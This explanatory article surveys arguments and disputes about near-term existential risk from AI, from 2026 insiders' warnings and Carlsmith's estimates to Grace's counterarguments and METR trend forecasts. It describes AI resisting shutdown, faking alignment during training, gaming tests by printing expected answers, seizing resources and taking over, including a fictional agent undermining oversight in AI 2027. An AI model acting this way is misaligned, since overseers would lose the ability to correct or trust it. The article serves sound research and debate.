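# Arguments for near-term existential risk from AI and criticisms of their extrapolation from trends

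## The claim, the people who make it and the terms used

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it for decades, mostly without saying when it might happen. By 2026, several researchers who build or study the most advanced systems had given dates for it, some only a few years away. Their critics argue that the researchers reached these dates by extrapolating recent trends in AI progress further than the evidence allows.

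The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), published by The Next Web, pointed out that he had called their safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, not fake. The replies focused on his claim that people building AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end ...".

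Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, replied the same night, saying Coxon was correct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, ">10% within the next decade", and his statement that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

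Two days after the resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied to a television host who had just interviewed Coxon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) flatly rejected the prediction of human extinction by 2030, chiefly because nobody had shown how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He thought superintelligence itself would presumably come eventually, though.

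The insiders' claims were narrower than the headlines. Coxon reported what other people believe and gave no probability. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, which Anthropic had not endorsed as a forecast. In a follow-up that NDTV quoted, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He said he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

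Some critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since frightening talk might raise a company's valuation or invite regulation that protects the leading firms. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. That is a decent answer for him, but not for Hubinger and Marks, who still work there. Marcus, who has no wish to flatter the labs, also thinks that at least some of the people making the claim really believe it. The two sides therefore mostly agree that the belief is sincere and disagree about whether it is well founded. People inside the labs see models before the public does, but they can still be sincerely wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a second-hand example, which doesn't settle much, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He remembered hearing in 2023 of a former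 OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

Paul Christiano gave a nearer date and a somewhat different outcome when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would run things on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (transcribed in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition or soon after. He put the odds of takeover within three years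 at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible.

A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and higher if developers race ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Dividing the first figure by the second does not give the chance that superintelligence leads to takeover, because only the second assumes no slowdown. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and conceded that few people share his proposed remedy, a halt to improving training algorithms until the labs can protect them from theft.

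Public warnings had been much vaguer three years earlier. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no date or probability, which helps explain how so many people could sign it. Marcus did not sign it, although he had signed an open letter two months before asking for a pause in AI development, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). By July 2026 the requests had become more concrete. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI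 companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" the technology.

### What the terms mean

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Extinction* is the death of every human. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) borrows the phrase "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" from the philosopher Toby Ord. People could lose that potential while remaining alive. A disaster that killed most people but left survivors able to rebuild would be neither extinction nor, on this definition, an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats literal extinction and the collapse of civilisation as separate outcomes.

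*Disempowerment* is a lasting loss of humans' collective ability to decide their own future, whether or not anyone dies. Takeover in Christiano's sense is disempowerment if it lasts. Whether every such loss would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values, and Carlsmith treats it as a separate premise. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans should keep power in all circumstances.

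*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, which is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned of human extinction from AI for many years, use a more demanding definition. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Including military capacity settles much of the question of who would win a conflict by definition, whereas the cognitive definition leaves it open.

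*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The standard example is a program that researchers trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The reward didn't match what the researchers intended, though nothing in the program had malfunctioned. Hinton described the general worry in Toronto, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

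*Extrapolation* means extending a measured pattern beyond the range in which it was measured. If a test score has doubled every year up to 2026, the points up to 2026 are data and the line from there to 2029 is an extrapolation, though it may be a good one. A favourite illustration is a lake filled by doubling the amount of water every 18 months. After 60 years the bed looks almost dry, and by year 85 the lake is full. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells this story but objects that exponential growth in a finite system must stop somewhere. Both points are correct, but neither establishes where AI is between the dry bed and the full lake.

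Finally, *near-term* means from a few years to about a decade. Near-term claims differ in outcome as well as date, and some of the best-known estimates are not near-term.

| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | Everyone dies | By the end of the decade | None; he reports that colleagues think it could happen |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Everyone dies | Next ten years | Above 10% |
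| Marcus, September 2026 | Everyone dies | By 2030 | It will not happen |
| Christiano, lecture, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next three years | About a coin flip if development continues at full speed |
| Christiano, interview, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Carlsmith, 2021, revised 2022 | Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity | By 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
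| Bensinger and colleagues, 2025 | Extinction | Whenever someone builds superintelligence with roughly current methods | The expected outcome |

Hubinger and Carlsmith both say "above 10%", but Hubinger's window is ten years and Carlsmith's was nearly fifty when he revised his estimate. Hubinger and Christiano could both be right, since a takeover might leave most people alive. Even people who know the subject easily miss these distinctions. Patel, hosting the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), introduced the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him at once, saying he thought misaligned AIs would probably be in charge in a couple of years without a substantial slowdown, but not that everyone would probably be dead by then.

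### The argument in four steps

Reduced to its skeleton, the case for near-term existential catastrophe runs as follows.

1. Very capable AI arrives soon.
2. It is misaligned, or people misuse it.
3. It can overpower human resistance.
4. The loss is permanent.

This argument is a shorter one similar to Carlsmith's, which has six premises. His first two are that it will be possible to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science and strategy, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. These correspond to the first step, except that he allows until 2070. The third is that safe versions of these systems will be much harder to build than versions that only look safe, and the fourth is that some systems will seek power once in use, causing more than a trillion dollars of harm. The fifth is that this power-seeking will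 grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and the sixth is that this outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument in similar places and treats the timeline as a precondition for the rest.

Carlsmith's argument covers only misaligned AI, but the second step above also allows for misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains that the two need separate handling because they depend on different assumptions about how capable the AI has to be. To help a malicious group design a lethal pathogen, a model needs expert knowledge of biology, but not goals of its own or the ability to outwit a government.

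Each step matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the overall probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

Data on trends, such as rising test scores or the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, bear mainly on the first factor. Suppose one person is certain that superintelligence will arrive within ten years but gives only a 10% chance that the other three steps all follow. Her overall estimate is 10%. A second person thinks there is a 10% chance of superintelligence in that time and a 90% chance that disaster would follow, so his overall estimate is 9%. Their totals are nearly the same, but they disagree about both how likely superintelligence is and what would follow it. A striking new result from an AI lab should raise his estimate considerably but not change hers, because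 she is already certain that superintelligence will arrive.

Real participants divide in much the same way. Marcus grants eventual superintelligence but objects to the third step. By contrast, the Brookings commentary argued in July 2025 that AI firms were not close to a dangerous system, but that building superintelligence before making progress on misalignment would be extremely risky. Its description of a slowdown in AI progress has proved mistaken, since by November 2026 Christiano was citing hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Its argument about misalignment didn't depend on a slowdown. Carlsmith likewise says that his main arguments do not need the relevant systems to appear in any particular period.

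The separation isn't perfect. If capable AI comes sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to align it, so a steep trend raises the second factor as well as the first. Measurements of how well AI systems break into computers are some evidence about the third. But a trend in test scores can't show what goals a future system will pursue, or whether people could recover from losing control of it.

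The camps in the dispute are loose. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction, whenever it comes. Christiano and Kokotajlo see a grave danger that humans will lose control within a few years unless the companies slow down. Hubinger and many others inside the labs consider the danger serious but keep building AI. According to Coxon's account in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026), those at Anthropic do so because they expect someone less careful to build powerful AI first. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives runaway self-improvement only a 10–20% chance over the next three years, but agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a plan for it. Marcus and the Brookings commentary argue for focusing instead on harms that AI is already causing.

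## The argument that misaligned AI would try to take control

Most misaligned AI would not threaten humanity as a whole. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only one during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the damage stops there. The case would be different if the system, without being asked, hacked into other computers to get more processing power or worked to stop engineers from disconnecting it. People who fear a takeover therefore have to explain why a system with a flawed objective would seek power.

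The argument that misaligned AI would try to take control has three premises: capable AI will pursue goals, training doesn't reliably give it the goals its makers intended, and most unintended goals would give it reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The conclusion is that a capable enough system would resist human control.

### From goals to resistance

The argument doesn't assume that an AI with goals has an inner life. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the argument's best-known version in September 2025 as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they explain that an AI "wants" something, in their sense, if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes and adapts to obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. Bensinger and colleagues give the chess program Stockfish as an example. It plays to win whatever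 its opponent does, but drops any particular plan as soon as the plan stops working.

AI companies want systems that do paid work to both solve problems and stay on task. A large engineering project runs into unforeseen problems, and a system that gave up or switched tasks at each one would never finish. Bensinger and colleagues conclude that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal.

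Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing goals into them. A training algorithm adjusts the huge number of values in a neural network so that the network's output scores better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the score alone determines which kinds of attempt the algorithm makes more likely.

Suppose a developer trains a system to write software and scores each program by how many automatic tests it passes. A correct program passes them all, but so does one that only recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, and such a program may be much easier to write. If the system writes one even occasionally, it gets full marks, and training makes it do so more often. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call this specification gaming, where a system technically follows its instructions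 but violates their intention. The boat that went round in circles collecting points is a simple case. Human graders don't remove the problem, because they can give high marks to an answer that only looks right.

Training can also go wrong when the score measures exactly what the developers want. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to play the video game CoinRun and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. Going to the coin and going to the end of the level had earned identical scores throughout training, so training did not favour one over the other. *IABIED Book Review*, a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses this case to distinguish two problems. *Outer alignment* means choosing the right objective to train for, which the boat's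 designers failed to do. *Inner alignment* means getting the system to adopt that objective as its own, which the CoinRun training failed to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about inner alignment, and they argue by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever traits led to the most descendants. It produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, because those tastes accompanied survival and reproduction at the time. People later learned how natural selection works but did not adopt its objective, and they invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. If AI training works in a similar way, a system could behave well in every situation its developers tried but pursue something else once its circumstances changed.

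Testing a system and retraining it when it misbehaves works less well if the system understands that it is in training. Whatever its goals, it would then have reason to behave well so that training left them unchanged, and developers would learn little from its good behaviour. Bensinger and colleagues add that penalising thoughts that look dangerous may only make them harder to detect. Carlsmith accepts that such deception is possible but points out how many conditions it needs. The system has to care about what happens after training, gain enough from release to make pretending worthwhile, and fool people who are looking for this deception.

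*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means to achieve them. Bostrom, following the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, listed several such means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. Bensinger and colleagues describe a system whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. To this system, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. A person reaching for the off switch is a worse obstacle, because the system can't move the ball once it is off. An engineer who wants to give the system a different goal is also an obstacle, because it would then stop moving the ball. The argument doesn't assume that the system fears death or is hostile to people.

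Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and a system's goal ranks one of them highest. Shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on keeps the other nine within reach. If each outcome is equally likely to be ranked highest, nine goals out of ten give the system a reason to stay on. Money and computing power are similarly useful because they bring more outcomes within reach.

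An OpenAI experiment produced a rudimentary version of this. Researchers trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over the barricade, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first, though they had no use for it themselves. The experiment shows that a system can learn to seize resources without being directly rewarded for it. It is weaker evidence that a system would resist people, as Carlsmith recognises, because the players may have done little planning and nobody was trying to train the behaviour out of them.

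A misaligned AI would also have to be capable enough for its resistance to human control to succeed. A weak system that obstructs its operators is a nuisance, but a capable one could anticipate their response, and it would have good reason to cooperate for as long as open resistance was likely to fail. Its behaviour could then change sharply without any change in its goals. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and can't plan around the people containing it.

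### Two estimates of the conclusion

Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certain that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They are confident that its goals would be misaligned because they think human values are a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have, and that training is an imprecise way to instill them. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a lottery, where nobody knows which number will win but someone with a single ticket can be very sure that hers won't. Bensinger and colleagues report that MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

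The lottery comparison works only if training resembles a random draw, and critics of the book focus on that assumption. Modern language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to be helpful, so they already represent ideas such as honesty and kindness that the later training can build on. Natural selection had no such starting point, because no early human had the concept of genetic fitness. Christiano has suggested selective breeding as a better comparison than evolution. People who bred animals for friendliness and checked each generation might get a long way before the method failed.

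Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a system may understand kindness perfectly without being moved by it. Bensinger and colleagues make the same point about ethics tests, which an AI could pass without having human values. This is true and weakens the critics' case, but it justifies uncertainty about what training instils, not 90% confidence that it will instil something lethal. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith grants that the worry about alien motives has real force but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* likewise accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects the claim that it is more than 98% likely.

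Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are harsher, complaining in an essay for the company Mechanize (reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*) that the book offers parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence. CoinRun provides a small part of an answer. It shows that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct score, but not how often this happens in systems that learn from most of what people have written.

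Carlsmith's report is more cautious, and its estimate is much lower. He assigns a conditional probability to each of his six premises and multiplies them.

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability | Running product | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | Progress may be slower |
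| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems might do the work |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Earlier, smaller failures would put people on guard |
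| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of total defeat |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The AI systems might create a good future |

The result is about 5%, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without restating the six figures. Small changes are enough to produce such a revision, since raising both 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and both 40% figures to 46% gives 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

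Carlsmith's 5% and MIRI's 90% are not directly comparable, because his figure includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such AI by 2070. His estimate rises to roughly 10% (5.1% divided by 52%) if such AI can be built by then and there are incentives to build it. The comparison still isn't exact, because Carlsmith's systems need to surpass the best humans only at certain important tasks, whereas MIRI's superintelligence surpasses them at everything. But a large gap remains, mostly because of disagreement about how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to failures.

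Multiplying several probabilities can give a low total even when each one is high. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give only 26%. To reach 90% overall, six premises would need to average just over 98%. Yudkowsky calls underestimating a conclusion in this way the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so dividing the same argument into more steps tends to produce a lower answer. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, for example, much else would probably have gone wrong too, and a forecaster who still pictured today's world would underestimate the chance of further escalation. Disaster might also happen in a way that doesn't require every premise to be true.

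Carlsmith concedes the last point and says his product is therefore a lower bound. He responds to the criticism about the number of steps by saying that merging them also causes problems, because a single question such as "will AI take over?" can hide how many separate things have to happen. He repeated this point in the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also redid the estimate with three premises instead of six. He gave a 65% chance that building the systems would be possible, 35% that safe ones would be much harder to build, and 20% that the unsafe ones would cause a catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the original. This is a weak check, because he already knew the six-premise result, and he doesn't claim much for it.

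*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but a forecaster could instead ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose that requires six things, each with an 80% chance. The chance of reaching safety is then 26%, and the chance of missing it is 74%. Avoiding extreme probabilities therefore makes catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's version and likely in the other. Carlsmith restated his premises in positive terms as a precaution, but he used the same steps and subtracted each probability from 100%, so this doesn't answer the objection. His six estimates are most useful for locating disagreements, and the overall probability deserves much less trust.

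### Doubts about goals and values

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, looks for flaws throughout the argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). She begins with the word "goal". The argument for takeover works best for a *utility maximiser*, an agent that gives every possible outcome a value and always takes the action with the highest expected value. Such an agent has at least some interest in controlling anything that affects the outcome. But no physical system is a perfect maximiser. Grace describes a range from thermostats to systems closer to perfect maximisers than humans are, and she thinks useful AI could fall well short of the dangerous end. For example, a robot could reliably tidy a house by following a huge set of reflexes such as "if in the hallway, move north", without ever looking for a novel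 way to guarantee a tidy house.

Grace also doubts that customers would pay for anything close to a maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If strongly goal-directed systems tend to cause trouble, customers have a reason to prefer less goal-directed ones.

Some theorists expect AI systems to become more dangerous on their own by making their preferences consistent. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to oranges and oranges to apples would pay to swap one fruit for another indefinitely, so it has a reason to fix its preferences. Grace replies that an agent can try to do this and fail. Her example is an agent that likes apples more than bananas, bananas as much as oranges, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides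 to value them the same as pears, but its preferences are still circular.

The best answer to Grace is that the argument doesn't need a perfect maximiser. Carlsmith deliberately avoids that idea and requires only systems that plan using a realistic picture of the world. Commercial evidence has also weakened Grace's case since 2022, when she could imagine demand staying mostly with systems that turn a prompt into text or a picture. By 2025, as Bensinger and colleagues observed, the leading companies were openly trying to build systems that pursue goals, because long tasks require it. Her point that goal-directedness is a matter of degree still holds, because a system can work persistently on a month-long project without ever considering most ways of completing it, including criminal ones.

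Grace next questions the assumption that a slightly wrong goal would be fatal. People's values differ, and probably would even after long reflection, yet most people don't regard a future shaped by someone else's values as equivalent to extinction. If an AI's values fell within the human range, or somewhat outside it, the outcome might be acceptable. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that human value is fragile, because if a single component such as boredom were removed, the best possible future might consist of one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. A system that learns values from many examples might similarly make only small errors.

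*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* argues that a system needs to be only as aligned as it is powerful. A badly misaligned chatbot that can't take any actions won't end the world. This makes weak systems less worrying, but it also means that systems need to be better aligned as they become more powerful.

Soares replied to the claim that small errors are harmless on the podcast Clearer Thinking. In the environment where humans evolved, the gap between enjoying sweet, fatty food and eating healthily was small, but it became large once people learned to manufacture Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what an AI pursues and what its developers want could likewise grow once the AI can reshape its surroundings. An image generator isn't tested under such changed conditions, since people judge its faces by much the same standard as the photographs it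 learned from.

The analogy with faces has a further weakness. A program that draws good faces has learned what faces look like, and a language model may well learn what people value with equal accuracy, but the dispute is about whether it will act on that knowledge. Grace acknowledges that training could produce a system that understands what its developers want and only pretends to want the same, in which case its real values might be almost anything. She thinks small errors are plausible if developers can avoid creating such a system. Her objection therefore succeeds against the claim that every imperfection is fatal, but it does not show that deception is unlikely.

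She also points out that takeover appeals mainly to agents that care about the distant future. Someone who only wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better chess research. People rarely plan a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI that does. Shorter-term goals would help, but they could still be dangerous if they extended beyond the time needed to seize power, which might be shorter for a more capable system.

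### Doubts about the pull of power

Philosophers have questioned how much instrumental convergence establishes about real systems. Carlsmith, also a philosopher, argues that it is an empirical claim, not a logical one. An AI could understand that seizing power would help it and still never consider doing so, because training had steered it away from such plans. Training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that developers can see. Carlsmith hopes this will be easy but suspects it will be "a delicate dance", since the system would have to use a full understanding of the world in all its planning while consistently ignoring one of the most useful facts about it.

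This also affects the counting argument, because staying on is better for nine goals out of ten only if every outcome is equally likely to be the system's favourite. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they could try to train a system to give a very low rank to any outcome in which it has disobeyed an instruction to stop. Instrumental convergence can't by itself show that misaligned power-seeking is likely, because that also depends on whether developers can do this reliably, which is again the inner alignment problem.

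A similar gap affects Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with pointing out that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice, so the minds people actually build might tend to have decent goals. Carlsmith doesn't think greater intelligence alone would bring this about. A program designed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became smarter, even if it came to understand what people mean by "good".

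Another reason for doubt is that few people devote their lives to acquiring power, and most want security and a reasonable income. Grace, for example, says she would like some good romance, and taking over the universe would in theory help, but it would take such an absurd amount of effort that the idea isn't worth considering. She suspects the same is true of most goals.

The strength of Grace's objection depends on how much an AI system would gain by taking control and how likely it would be to succeed. Suppose a system wants to raise Amazon's market share, as in one of Grace's examples. It expects to achieve 60% of what it wants by working within the law, 100% if it seizes control of the economy, and nothing if it tries and fails. Seizing control is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 60%. But if its goal has no natural limit, and control of the economy would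 bring a thousand times as much of what it wants as lawful work, a chance above 0.1% is enough. The objection is persuasive for modest goals and for systems that would probably lose, but it gets weaker as systems become more capable. Grace agrees that an AI would probably find takeover easier than a human would. She doubts the difference is large enough to make an option that is laughable for a person the obvious choice for a machine.

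Part of that doubt comes from her view that intelligence gives less power than the argument assumes. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his advantage to knowledge and institutions that other people built up over generations. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. By the same reasoning, a single AI somewhat smarter than any human shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. Its influence would depend on whether people let it own property, earn money and make decisions.

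The reply is that one clever individual may be the wrong comparison, because developers can run many copies of a system, and Grace herself expects AI to be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Carlsmith adds that no single system has to dominate. No one person rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how humans run it, and people could be in a similar position if misaligned systems did most of the world's scientific and economic work. The number of AI systems and the authority people give them therefore matter more than how far any one system surpasses a human genius.

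Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much. Corporations pursue goals that don't match humanity's interests, and large firms can do far more than any individual, so the same premises would seem to show that corporations will destroy the world. An obvious response is that corporations consist of people, who may refuse to take part in something monstrous. Carlsmith makes much the same distinction, saying that human abilities constrain corporations and human values guide them. Grace accepts that there may be such differences but says that the argument then has to include them explicitly, as a premise that AI systems will be more capable than corporations, more single-minded, or harder for people to restrain, and by enough to matter. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern on these grounds, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly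 likely.

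## The argument that this could happen within a few years

The argument that misaligned AI would seek control does not depend on whether such AI arrives in 2027 or in 2070, the end of the period Carlsmith considered. Anyone who expects the danger within a few years also needs an argument about timing. One common approach extends a curve of AI capability until it reaches some important level. Another adds a feedback loop, in which progress speeds up once AI systems do AI research.

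### From a trend to a date

Forecasters most often use the curve for the *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

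Forecasters get a date by picking a threshold and counting the doublings needed to reach it. In late 2025, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with error bars from under two hours to over twenty. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take just over five more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is three years, so AI would manage month-long projects by the end of 2028. At four months per doubling, it is about 20 months, which moves the date to the summer of 2027. METR's original paper, which extended the slower trend from an earlier starting point, gave a date of 2030.

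Any of these dates can be right only if the trend continues and the threshold means what the forecaster thinks it means. One of the METR paper's main authors asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. The test tasks involve no exchanges with people, so the results can't answer this question. To predict a catastrophe, a forecaster also has to show that something dangerous would follow from reaching the threshold. A system that completes a month-long software project unaided is not a superintelligence, and a forecaster who stops there has predicted only an upheaval in the software industry.

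Proponents rely on a feedback loop for the rest of the argument. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a cycle in which more capable AI adds research labour to the total research effort, which then produces more capable AI. An *intelligence explosion* follows only if the cycle keeps accelerating. Suppose one step of improvement takes 12 months, and the resulting systems complete an equally large step in 8. If every later step also takes two-thirds as long as the one before, any number of steps will fit into three years. But if improvements get harder to find, so that later steps take 14 months and then 16, progress slows even though AI is helping.

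The argument that automating AI research would soon lead to superintelligence makes three assumptions. AI has to be able to do all of AI research, including deciding which experiments are worth running. Nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, must slow the research down. The resulting skill also has to carry over to other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this last assumption, because data from outside AI research may take a long time to collect. They can accept that AI will soon automate AI research without expecting superintelligence soon afterwards.

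### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast that combines the two approaches is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, released it on 3 April 2025. According to the nonprofit's *Our first project*, AI agents take off by 2026 in the story, AI does all the coding from early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows late that year.

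In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI systems take over its research, and the people managing them become fewer and more sidelined. A system called Agent-4 starts to undermine human oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI takes over, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control and things turn out fairly well.

The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Both can be true of the same forecast. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and also give a 50% chance that the event will happen after 2029. Public statements didn't always make this distinction clear. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) quotes Kokotajlo predicting AI agents "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". In November 2025 the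 authors added a note to the scenario's website to clear up the misunderstanding.

They also published a timeline model for the first big milestone, the *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The simpler of the model's two methods started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while a colleague thought six weeks would be enough.

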